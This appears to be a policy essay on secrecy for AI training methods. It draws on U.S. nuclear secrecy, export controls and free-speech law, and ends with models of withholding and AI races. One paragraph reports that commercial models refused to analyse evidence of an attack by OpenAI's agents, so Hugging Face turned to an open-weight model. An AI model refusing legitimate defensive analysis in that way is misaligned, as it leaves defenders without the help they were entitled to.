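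The company in the example could therefore break the rules by explaining a controlled technology to its own engineer in California if she was a Chinese citizen on a temporary visa. Explaining the same technology to an American who worked for its closest rival would not count as an export. Whether the company needs a licence depends on the technology and the engineer's nationality, so it might need one for her but not for a British colleague.

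The regulations also stop covering technology once someone publishes it without restricting who may read it. They similarly exempt fundamental research, which is research that the researchers intend to publish and haven't agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons. A company that keeps its training method secret can't claim the research exemption. It can usually take an unclassified method outside the regulations by publishing it, but a person who fears acceleration would consider publication the worst outcome.

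In January 2025 the Commerce Department went further with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which put the weights of some advanced AI models under export control. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. The rule covered only the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It didn't cover the methods used to train them.

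The rule required a licence to send these weights abroad, with an exception for companies based in eighteen close partners of the United States, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, if they met certain conditions. Much like the nuclear rules, it treated allies as safe recipients. An American company could pass its weights to an American rival within the country without exporting them.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the department announced that it would rescind and replace it. It also told its officials not to enforce the rule. Whether a replacement is in force in late 2026 makes little difference to the example. Even the original rule would have left the company free to use the method and share it with its American rival, and a new rule could change this only if it covered more than exports.

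### When a model's output is a nuclear secret

A training method is not Restricted Data, but the models it produces might contain some. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the instructions from public sources.

The argument relies mainly on a 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had put the article together from interviews and public information. The government argued that the danger came from "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", and a federal judge temporarily blocked publication. A language model also combines scattered public facts, and may do so far more often than any journalist.

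Zhang and Henderson write that if a company keeps a model's weights to itself and can filter what users see, perhaps only a dangerous answer would count as Restricted Data. If it releases the weights, filtering becomes extremely difficult, and the weights themselves might be "born secret" from the moment training put the nuclear information into them. They also warn that AI companies may have weakened their own defence by repeatedly saying in public that their models could create nuclear risks. The judge in 1979 seems to have inferred the magazine's "reason to believe" from the danger of the article.

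They rate the chance of liability as high, which seems more confident than one preliminary ruling can support. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the defendant was a publisher who knew what the article said. A developer may not know what its model will produce or whether a given answer is correct. The argument for liability is stronger against a company that has tested its model, found a working bomb design and released the weights anyway.

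If the argument is right, the Atomic Energy Act could keep a set of weights from an American rival as well as from the public, but only because the weights contain nuclear information. The act would not affect a stronger model that lacked this information. However, Zhang and Henderson want the government to test AI systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets through their own research, so a better training method might eventually bring a model under the act, though only after the company had built the model.

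They also suggest that the act may prevent individual states from regulating nuclear information from AI, because federal law already occupies the field. They doubt that controlling information is the best approach. If ordinary people have models that can work out nuclear secrets, they write, governments should perhaps concentrate on later steps toward a weapon. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources and concluded that the country needed stronger safeguards on plutonium.

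### The free-speech objection

A law that stopped the company from telling its rival would restrict speech between Americans about something one of them had discovered. The First Amendment makes such laws hard to defend, especially when the government tries to block speech in advance. The Atomic Energy Act allows this by letting the Attorney General ask a court to stop a person who "is about to" break it.

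Before the 1954 revision, a congressman quoted by Galison asked whether a physicist who had never seen a classified document could write a newspaper article and find that it was classified. Oscar Ruebhausen of the New York City Bar Association answered that he was troubled too, because the law had no exception for "the wholly innocent communication".

In the *Progressive* case, the government argued that public facts can become a grave danger once someone combines them, and that national security then justifies blocking publication. The judge accepted this with some reluctance, reasoning that a mistake in the magazine's favour might contribute to a nuclear war, after which nobody would have any rights to protect. The government dropped the case later that year, after other publications printed similar information, and no appeal court decided whether the "born secret" doctrine is constitutional.

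The same answer would be weaker for a training method. A hydrogen bomb can obviously kill people on a mass scale, while a method that saves computing power has many harmless uses, and experts disagree about how likely it is to lead to disaster. The government would also have to explain why the method must be kept even from Americans with no hostile purpose. Evidence that a particular method led directly to systems nobody could control might persuade a court, but weaker evidence probably would not.

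The other three laws mostly avoid this conflict. The classification order covers the government's own information, secrecy orders apply to patent applicants, and export controls generally exempt published work. These limits protect speech, and they are also why the laws reach so few private exchanges between Americans.

A limit on what the company may train would probably face a weaker First Amendment objection, because running a large computing cluster is more conduct than speech. The company might argue that software is expression, citing *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But the court also accepted that the government may regulate code for what it does, if the regulation meets the constitutional test.

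## The nuclear record of secrecy against allies and domestic firms

Nuclear secrecy has often been applied to allies and domestic companies as well as enemies. American officials withheld nuclear knowledge from Britain while the two countries were allies in the Second World War. They later asked West Germany and the Netherlands to keep their own inventions secret, and told private companies that research the companies had paid for was a state secret. An AI laboratory that kept a training method from everybody would also be excluding friends, so these cases are a test of how far secrecy can extend beyond enemies.

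### Szilard's campaign to withhold fission research

Scientists made the first attempt at nuclear secrecy without a government. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, more than five years before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. He applied for a British patent in 1934. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the patent office withheld the patent from publication at Szilard's request, and it appeared only in 1949.

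According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard suggested to the head of physics at Oxford in 1935 that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

In January 1939 Szilard learned that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that a chain reaction could lead to bombs "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". He feared both the technology itself and an enemy having it.

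Szilard's remedy was meant to keep results only from the enemy. He recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he wanted the physicists of England, France and America to discuss the matter privately. His friend Victor Weisskopf sent the French a proposal by telegram on 31 March. Authors would submit papers to journals as usual, so they could later prove who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts, and nobody asked them to stop experimenting.

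Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, as did a competing group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but agreed to hold back a paper if the majority wanted that.

Joliot refused in early April, for several reasons his colleagues later recalled. He believed in open international science. He also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A team that stayed quiet might lose the credit to one that published, and then struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which Joliot expected long before any bomb. He thought private copies would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An inaccurate American news report also gave the impression that the Washington group had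 already announced the French team's main result.

In his correspondence with Szilard, Joliot agreed with the principle of a pact but said that, to be effective, it had to cover every laboratory capable of working on the question. Szilard argued that if the Americans kept silent, they could read Joliot's results while he couldn't read theirs, and that this disadvantage would eventually persuade him to join. That might have worked against a single holdout who needed other people's results, but the head of the Columbia group decided that secrecy was hopeless and let the American papers be published.

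Joliot's team then published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. According to Weart, it led to the first approaches to the British and German governments, and perhaps to some early Soviet interest.

### Self-censorship in 1940

Szilard tried again to limit publication after war broke out in Europe. A new American government committee on uranium would not impose secrecy, and an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard withheld his long paper on reactor design. He also proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, because they still had careers to build.

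In June, two Berkeley scientists published a step on the route to plutonium without seeing its military importance. Their colleagues protested, some from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then arranged for journals to send him papers on uranium before publication. His committee released the harmless ones and circulated the others to a limited number of researchers. It promised to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates. Within a few weeks American fission research had disappeared from the journals, although no law required this.

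One of the results withheld that year was Fermi and Herbert Anderson's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor could therefore use graphite, a form of carbon much easier to obtain than heavy water. German scientists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon would not work, and never got enough heavy water. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is hard to know, because Germany also never put industrial resources on the American scale into its project.

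The secrecy also affected allies. Joliot's collaborators had escaped to England committed to heavy water, and the British followed their lead and considered carbon an unlikely choice. Breit's system was meant to keep results from the dictatorships, but keeping them out of journals kept them from everyone who wasn't on the mailing list. The Americans on the list used what they knew, and Fermi's team started the first reactor, built with graphite, in December 1942.

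### The dispute with Britain in 1943

In 1941, Britain was ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research. Physicists in Britain had calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily, and their work helped persuade American officials that a bomb was practical. When President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that October, the British responded coolly. A year later the Americans had moved ahead, and now they had doubts about sharing.

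In January 1943 James Conant, a chemist who helped direct the American programme, introduced a rule that the United States would give Britain information only if Britain could use it to help win the current war. The rule applied a need-to-know test to a whole country. Britain had no large plants for making bomb material and was unlikely to build any before the war ended, so the rule cut it off from most of the work on plants and from the design of the bomb.

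The stated reasons were wartime security and efficiency, but commerce also mattered. Conant and Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, suspected that Britain wanted the knowledge for its industry after the war. Their suspicions grew because Wallace Akers, Britain's chief representative in the talks, came from the chemical company ICI. American officials also disliked a 1942 agreement between Britain and the Soviet Union to exchange information about new weapons.

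The Americans worried mainly about losing an advantage to Britain, even though Britain intended no harm. Bostrom calls this a competitiveness hazard. With a hostile state, they would have worried about what it might do with a bomb. Britain in turn considered building its own plants, which would have taken money and scientists away from the war.

Winston Churchill complained to Roosevelt repeatedly, and in July he told Bush that he had no interest in the commercial side. Churchill and Roosevelt settled the matter in the Quebec Agreement, signed on 19 August 1943. They promised that their countries would never use the bomb against each other, and that neither would use it against anyone else or give information to a third party without the other's consent. Britain also accepted that the American President would decide its share of any post-war industrial advantages, because the United States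 was bearing most of the cost.

The agreement restored full exchange between scientists who worked on the same part of the problem. It left exchange on the design and operation of large plants to special arrangements between the two sides. British scientists soon joined the American project, including the laboratory at Los Alamos, where they helped to improve the bomb's design. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed what he learned to the Soviet Union, so sharing with an ally also helped a future enemy.

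The clause on third parties excluded France, even though French physicists had brought their research to England in 1940 and were working for the British. In late 1944 Hans Halban, who had received Weisskopf's telegram five years earlier, visited Joliot in newly liberated Paris. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, protested angrily. Joliot, who had refused to keep his own findings secret in 1939, was now among those excluded.

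### Britain's exclusion and return

After the war, British leaders expected the partnership to continue because Roosevelt had signed a note in 1944 promising that it would. When Congress passed the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, few of its members knew about the wartime agreements. The act kept the bomb project's controls on information, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* describes as comprehensive and rigid, and made no exception for Britain.

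In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build an atomic bomb, and Britain tested one off the coast of Western Australia on 3 October 1952. Several of the scientists in charge, including their leader, William Penney, had worked at Los Alamos, which gave them a large advantage. A law could close American files to them, but they still remembered a good deal of what they had learned there.

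The United States and Britain began limited exchanges earlier, but full cooperation resumed in July 1958, when Congress amended the law and the two governments signed a new defence agreement. By then Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet launch of the first satellite had made American leaders keener on allied help. The amended law let the United States share weapon improvements only with allies that had already made substantial progress of their own.

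The American exclusion of Britain probably slowed the British bomb programme and certainly made it more expensive, but didn't stop it. It left two friendly countries running separate programmes for twelve years. British ministers also wanted a bomb for prestige and in case America abandoned Europe, so they might have built one even without the exclusion. Still, the example should discourage anyone who wants fewer laboratories racing to build advanced AI, because Britain regained access to American cooperation by building its own bomb, which the secrecy had made harder.

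### Asking allies to hide the gas centrifuge

The centrifuge case came closer to a pact among all capable developers. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, and most bombs and reactors need a higher concentration. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed, so the heavier atoms drift outwards and the lighter uranium-235 becomes more concentrated near the centre. A plant links many centrifuges in a cascade, and each stage enriches the gas a little further.

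American officials were already wary of gas centrifuges in 1954. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes how Brazil tried to buy three from a company in occupied West Germany. The machines would have taken many years to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and the Brazilians said they wanted them for peaceful uses. The occupying powers blocked the sale at American insistence, but Brazil got its centrifuges a few years later, after the occupation ended.

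Gernot Zippe, an Austrian whom the Soviets had captured during the war, helped them develop a much simpler centrifuge and later reproduced it at the University of Virginia. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) cites R. Scott Kemp's account, in which a team of no more than 15 people at Union Carbide, a government contractor, then mastered the design within 15 months and ran a cascade at 80 per cent efficiency.

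This alarmed the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of American nuclear work. The existing enrichment method, gaseous diffusion, needed vast plants that consumed hundreds or thousands of megawatts. Union Carbide estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need four megawatts and could fit in a modest building, so many countries might be able to make weapons material in secret.

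The commission could classify American work, but West Germany had the most advanced Western programme known to American officials, and both German and Dutch scientists were working openly. In an article on secrecy in early Cold War Europe, Machiel Kleemans notes that the Netherlands and Norway had asked the United States for classified information in 1946, but by 1960 the Americans were asking Europeans to classify their own.

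A delegation visited Bonn, The Hague and London in July 1960. The main stated reason was to prevent more countries from getting the bomb. John McCone, who chaired the commission, told Congress that "it isn't the Soviets we're worried about" and named Japan, Israel, Egypt and Argentina. The Soviets already had the centrifuge, which led one senator to ask how secret it could be. Some of the countries McCone named were friendly, so he was not simply dividing countries into allies and enemies. It was acceptable for the West Germans and the Dutch to have the knowledge, provided that they stopped passing it on.

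Others suspected a commercial motive. Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, warned that German companies might see the request as an American attempt to keep its monopoly on reactor fuel. McCone gave some grounds for this suspicion when he suggested privately that cheap American fuel could discourage other countries from entering the market. But the records Burr presents contain much more discussion of bombs than of sales.

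The German government feared that secret research would look like a weapons programme, which it had promised not to have. It also said that German law would not let it classify the work if the British or Dutch left theirs open. Joliot had set a similar condition in 1939. The German condition was easier to meet because the Western work that mattered was in four countries whose governments could all order secrecy. By early 1961 all four had agreed. They put nothing formal in writing, and people later called the arrangement a "gentlemen's agreement".

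News of the talks leaked within weeks. A trade publication described the American request in accurate detail, and in October the story reached the front pages of the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. Readers around the world learned from the attempt to hide the centrifuge that there was a cheaper way to make bomb material. None of these reports disclosed a working design, but they did the kind of damage Bostrom warned about when he wrote that concealment can reveal which ideas are valuable.

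### American companies and the centrifuge

McCone reported in 1960 that General Electric and Dow Chemical wanted to develop centrifuges without classification. The commission refused to leave the technology unclassified and gave few people access to it. Burr finds that by the end of 1966 no more than 600 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with about 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and roughly half a million for nuclear weapons information. Some companies continued centrifuge research at their own expense under government controls until the commission ended private work in 1967.

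This case comes closest to keeping a method from loyal domestic competitors. The companies were American, and nobody accused them of planning to build a bomb. The concern was that the technology would be more likely to spread as more organisations had it.

Secrecy may also have slowed centrifuge development. Hartman warned that classification could hold it back, and the German centrifuge scientist Wilhelm Groth thought state secrecy would discourage research and investment. Both men saw this as a drawback, but someone who fears the acceleration of AI would welcome a similar slowdown, which is a fair argument for classifying AI methods even where the holder remains free to use them. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because the governments kept paying for centrifuge research themselves.

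### How much time the secret bought

Union Carbide's second study, in 1964, estimated how long a country would need to build a centrifuge plant, according to the National Security Archive. The estimates give a rough idea of what American knowledge was worth to other countries. The examples come from the company's 1960 study, which used the same three classes.

| Type of country | Without knowledge of US work | With some knowledge of US work |
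|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany or Sweden | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate, such as Israel or Brazil | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Non-industrial, such as Cuba or Egypt | Not possible alone | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

On these figures, secrecy delayed a capable country by two or three years. The exact numbers are unreliable, because this is a contractor's forecast and Union Carbide had raised its estimate for industrial countries from five years to eight since 1960. Such a delay could still matter a great deal in AI if safety researchers used it well.

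The best-known failure came in the mid-1970s, when the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from the Netherlands. His network later supplied Iran and North Korea. This theft from inside a cooperating ally shows the weakness of a pact whose members all keep working on the technology. Pakistan needed more than the stolen designs, however. It also had to buy specialised equipment abroad through secret procurement networks, and export controls gave other governments a second chance to stop it. They made only a half-hearted effort because they had other Cold War priorities.

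Historians disagree about how much Iran gained from A. Q. Khan's help. Feroz Khan, a historian of the Pakistani bomb, writes that it gave Iran a head start. Kemp argues that Iran could have developed more effectively with the simpler Soviet type of centrifuge. If he is right, the Dutch designs mattered less than the people guarding them believed, because a patient country could do well without them.

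### KMS Fusion and SILEX

The government has also claimed secrets that private companies developed. Laser fusion squeezes a tiny pellet of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fuse, and some of the physics resembles that of a hydrogen bomb. In the late 1960s Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, became convinced the method could produce energy. According to Scienceline, the Atomic Energy Commission showed no interest, so he did theoretical studies with Defense Department money and then turned to Keeve Siegel, a physics professor and entrepreneur. Siegel founded KMS Fusion to pursue the idea.

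The Atomic Energy Commission's *Classification Bulletin WNP-23*, issued in April 1969, made classified information about a laser Restricted Data if it disclosed a use in designing or making atomic weapons. Brueckner later told an American Institute of Physics interviewer that he had gone to the commission's director of classification, and that KMS had sought patents and obtained approval to continue.

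It is debatable how far KMS's method was a private invention. LastTechAge's *KMS Fusion* (2015), a personal blog and not a strong source, says that officials justified classification by citing Brueckner's earlier work at Los Alamos. Secrecy didn't stop the company, which built a large laser and in 1974 reported neutrons from laser-driven fusion, while government laboratories continued similar research.

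SILEX is a laser process for enriching uranium that an Australian company developed in the 1990s, later with money from the American enrichment company USEC. The United States and Australia agreed to control the technology, and in 2001 the Department of Energy classified it as Restricted Data. A compact laser plant could be as hard to detect as a centrifuge plant, but the department still wanted a trusted company to develop SILEX. In 2012 American regulators licensed a General Electric venture to build a commercial plant, but the venture never built it.

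Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, corrected its claim that SILEX was the only case in which the government had classified privately generated information under the Atomic Energy Act. A former director of the department's classification office remembered that officials had treated some KMS technology as classified, and his successor knew of another laser enrichment process. The successor also pointed to a 1972 public notice in which the Atomic Energy Commission instructed "any person" working on isotope separation to report a process as soon as it worked, so that the commission could advise on secrecy.

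These cases were a small part of the system. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) counted 1,117 patent secrecy orders that the Department of Energy had renewed in one year. Of these, 924 covered the government's own inventions and only 76 covered privately owned applications. Orders on private applications lasted 11 years on average.

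### What control of fissile material added

Every government in these cases went on using the knowledge it denied to others. The United States built bombs while it withheld nuclear knowledge from Britain. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands classified their centrifuge technology and then formed a joint company, Urenco, to enrich uranium with it. The commission ended private centrifuge research in 1967 but continued its own programme through contractors. The cases are therefore good evidence that secrecy can extend to allies and domestic firms, but in these cases no government kept a method secret in order to leave it unused.

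Unlike secrecy, control of fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb) restricts a physical ingredient. A law article reprinted by the House Committee on Government Operations argues that information is not the main obstacle to a bomb, since a country also needs skilled scientists, expensive plants and enough fissile material. Someone who has memorised a design still needs several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium.

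In 1960, Commission staff recommended classifying the centrifuge. They recognised that classification could protect only the newest advances, so they also wanted safeguards on exported machines and controls on the uranium trade. Like American reactor licences, these measures could restrain even a country that had invented the technology itself. Inspectors can also verify compliance by weighing uranium and comparing it with a plant's records, but they cannot check whether an engineer still knows a design.

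Controlling materials and controlling knowledge depend on each other. During and after World War II, the United States and Britain bought much of the world's best uranium ore, partly to keep it from the Soviet Union. The Soviets used poorer ore to produce plutonium for a bomb whose design their spies had copied from Los Alamos. The shortage of good ore would have hindered them more if the design had stayed secret.

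Material controls can be as selective as secrecy. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons but requires inspections in countries that have none. But a limit on material can also bind the countries that propose it. Around 1960, diplomats discussed an agreement under which every country, including the United States, would stop producing fissile material for weapons. The United States stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964, when it already had a large stockpile.

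It was difficult to check that others had stopped. A. E. Cameron, a chemist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, studied the question for the American government in 1961 and concluded that inspectors would have a very poor chance of finding a centrifuge plant built to stay hidden.

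## Mathematical models of withholding and racing

Union Carbide's centrifuge estimates gave a length of delay for each type of country, but they didn't show how much it matters who is delayed. Mathematical models can help with that, because a modeller can change one assumption and hold the others fixed. Modellers have to invent most of their numbers, so their results are poor evidence about how dangerous AI is, though better evidence about which assumptions an argument depends on.

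### Whom withholding delays

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) considers a laboratory that has already built an AI model useful for both attack and defence, such as one that finds weaknesses in software. If it withholds the model, others look for substitutes. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, may be able to steal the weights, train an imitation on the model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model. Defenders with little money, such as small hospitals or the people who maintain free software, often lack these options. Withholding the model may therefore cause a longer delay for the people who would repair the weaknesses than for those who would exploit them.

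Each group in the model finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ (lambda), and waits 1/λ years on average. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years and defenders about 1.43. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Release makes a difference at that time only if the group would otherwise still have no substitute. If access gives a group capability q, release therefore raises the group's expected capability at time t by q × e^(−λt).

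| Time since release | Added to adversaries | Added to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.39q | 0.50q |
| 2 years | 0.15q | 0.25q |
| 3 years | 0.06q | 0.12q |

If the model is equally useful to both groups, release always adds more to the group that is slower to find substitutes. For example, if adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, release adds 0.82q to the adversaries after one year and only 0.22q to the defenders. Adversaries can also gain more despite finding substitutes faster, if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

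Commey doesn't think a larger gain for defenders is enough to justify release. He weighs each group's gain by the good or harm the group does with it. He also includes opportunists, who would misuse a model only if they could get it easily. Their rate is close to zero, so release gives them almost all of q. Finally, he adds a penalty because nobody can recall published weights.

He then compares four policies: controlled access on the laboratory's own servers, early access for selected defenders followed by general release, immediate publication of the weights with safeguards, and immediate publication without them. Each policy is best for some values of the inputs, and the ranking depends heavily on the ranges he allows for them. Controlled access is best in about 8 per cent of cases with narrow ranges and 32 per cent with wide ones. These figures reflect his choice of inputs and are not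 probabilities.

Early access for defenders works only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute. Commey's formula gives a one-year head start about a 70 per cent chance of success under his baseline, which assumes fairly quick defenders. With slow defenders (a rate of 0.5) and fast adversaries (a rate of 4), the chance falls to 11 per cent, and a longer head start would hardly raise it.

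Nobody has measured the rates. The closest evidence Commey cites is a July 2026 finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap only covers the time between releases, and a group may need much longer to get a model working. The developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which a small hospital won't have.

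Restrictions can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, commercial models refused to analyse the evidence because it contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face finished the analysis with an open-weight model on its own computers. This is a real example of Commey's concern, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

### Counting every recipient's use as harm

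Commey counts capability in defenders' hands as protection. Someone who fears acceleration might count it as harm, at least if the laboratory is withholding a training method that every recipient would use to build stronger AI. Commey doesn't consider that case, and the extension of his formula below is not his.

After one year at the baseline rates, release adds 0.39q to adversaries and 0.50q to the other group, for a total of 0.88q when summed before rounding. If all of it is harm, no benefit to defenders offsets it. Faster substitution by adversaries strengthens the case for release in Commey's model, but in the extension it only reduces what withholding achieves. Even if adversaries found a substitute immediately, withholding would still keep 0.50q from the other group.

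The trade-off between groups therefore disappears, and only the total delay matters. Withholding delays adversaries by 1.05 years on average and defenders by 1.43, for a total of 2.48 years. The defenders' delay, which was the main objection to withholding, becomes the larger part of its benefit. A policy that delayed one group by 2 years and the other by 0.48 would do equally well. If the adversaries' use were twice as harmful, their delay would count twice, but delaying either group would still be a benefit.

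The total is the right measure if harm grows with the number of groups that have the method and how long they have it. If one careless builder is enough to cause a disaster, the date when the first group finds a substitute matters more. If the groups search independently, their rates add, so the first of the two succeeds after about seven months on average. With five groups searching at the defenders' rate, the first succeeds after three to four months on average. Withholding achieves much less on this measure, and even less as more laboratories join the search.

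On either measure, withholding does not affect the discoverer, which has the method from the start. The extension also suits training methods better than finished models. A hospital that uses a finished model to repair its software protects itself without bringing stronger AI any closer, so Commey's original version makes more sense for many finished models.

In both versions, the result depends on each group searching independently at its own constant rate. If the method leaked to a public website, everyone would get it at once and the difference between the groups would vanish. The model also begins after the laboratory has finished its work, so it leaves out how withholding affects the race to build the next system.

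### A race between teams that can skimp on safety

During a race, developers may be more or less careful depending on how far along they think their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).

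Precautions slow a team down, so each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that harms every team.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, e. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With a higher μ, capabilities vary over a wider range, so skill matters more and skimping on safety gains relatively little.

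Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. They consider three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, not even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows all of them. A simple example has two teams, with enmity 1 and a μ of 2.

If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose complete safety. If one team lowered its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.005. Its own success is worth 1 to it and its rival's is worth 0, so the extra wins would add 0.005 to its expected payoff. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it would now run an extra 1 per cent risk of disaster, which would subtract 0.005. The two effects cancel, so the team has no reason to lower its safety.

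If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability. A weak team takes more risk because it would otherwise probably lose. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment with a similar result.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Any more safety would give its rival a reason to cut corners and overtake it. The table shows the risk of disaster for three pairs of teams.

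| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.4 | 20% | 80% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 80% | 80% |

Publicity makes the race safe if one team is far ahead, because the leader can see that it has room for precautions, but far more dangerous if two strong teams are nearly level. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the overall risk by averaging over all the capabilities that chance might assign. Their formulas give these results.

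| Teams | Enmity | μ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that it was also fairly realistic, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. It is less realistic for frontier developers in 2026, who test their own models constantly. They mostly choose between keeping their position private and publishing it. Publishing it increases the risk in the first row and reduces it in the fourth, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less.

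More teams usually make the race more dangerous. In the Armstrong model, when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, going from two teams to five raises the risk from nothing to 60 per cent. But if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams reduce the danger by making a weak, reckless team less likely to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a related 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing the same resources among more firms leads them to favour speed.

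These results concern only knowledge of position. The model treats capabilities as fixed, but publishing a training method would change them. Suppose the weak team in the second pair learned the leader's methods and rose from 0.4 to 1.4, while the leader stayed at 1.6. If capabilities were public, the risk would rise from 0 to 80 per cent. The model therefore gives a reason to keep methods secret even where it supports openness about position.

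The danger of publicity comes from the model's assumption that the team with the best score always wins. A tiny lead is then worth as much as a huge one, so evenly matched teams have a strong incentive to sacrifice safety for it. The model also assumes that only the winner's system can do harm. Because it leaves out time, each team chooses once and can't slow down later, respond to a rival's move or make an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams would need for an agreement.

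### When luck also decides the winner

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. Their model is an otherwise similar race between two states, with an added number, m, that sets how decisive a small advantage is. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)). A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 88 per cent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues used.

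Races usually become more dangerous as m rises, because competitors gain more by cutting corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate that, with a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, publicity is more dangerous than private knowledge if m is above 6 and safer if m is below 6.

The reason is that when luck starts to matter more, states respond differently depending on whether capabilities are public. If they are public and two states are level, each can see that cutting corners no longer gains it much, and both quickly become more careful. If each state knows only its own capability, it cannot tell whether the race is close or already lost. A weak state therefore keeps cutting corners, and it wins more often because luck matters more.

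Publicity may add little risk even in a very decisive race. In the Armstrong formulas, which describe the most decisive race possible, a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9 give a risk of about 49 per cent in both conditions. The harm from publicity depends on μ and enmity as well as on decisiveness.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers have to search many ideas for one that works, and high when they are improving an existing technology. Training larger models by familiar methods looks like the second case, which is a reason to worry about publishing one's position in the race. A laboratory that believes the field still needs an unknown breakthrough has less reason to worry.

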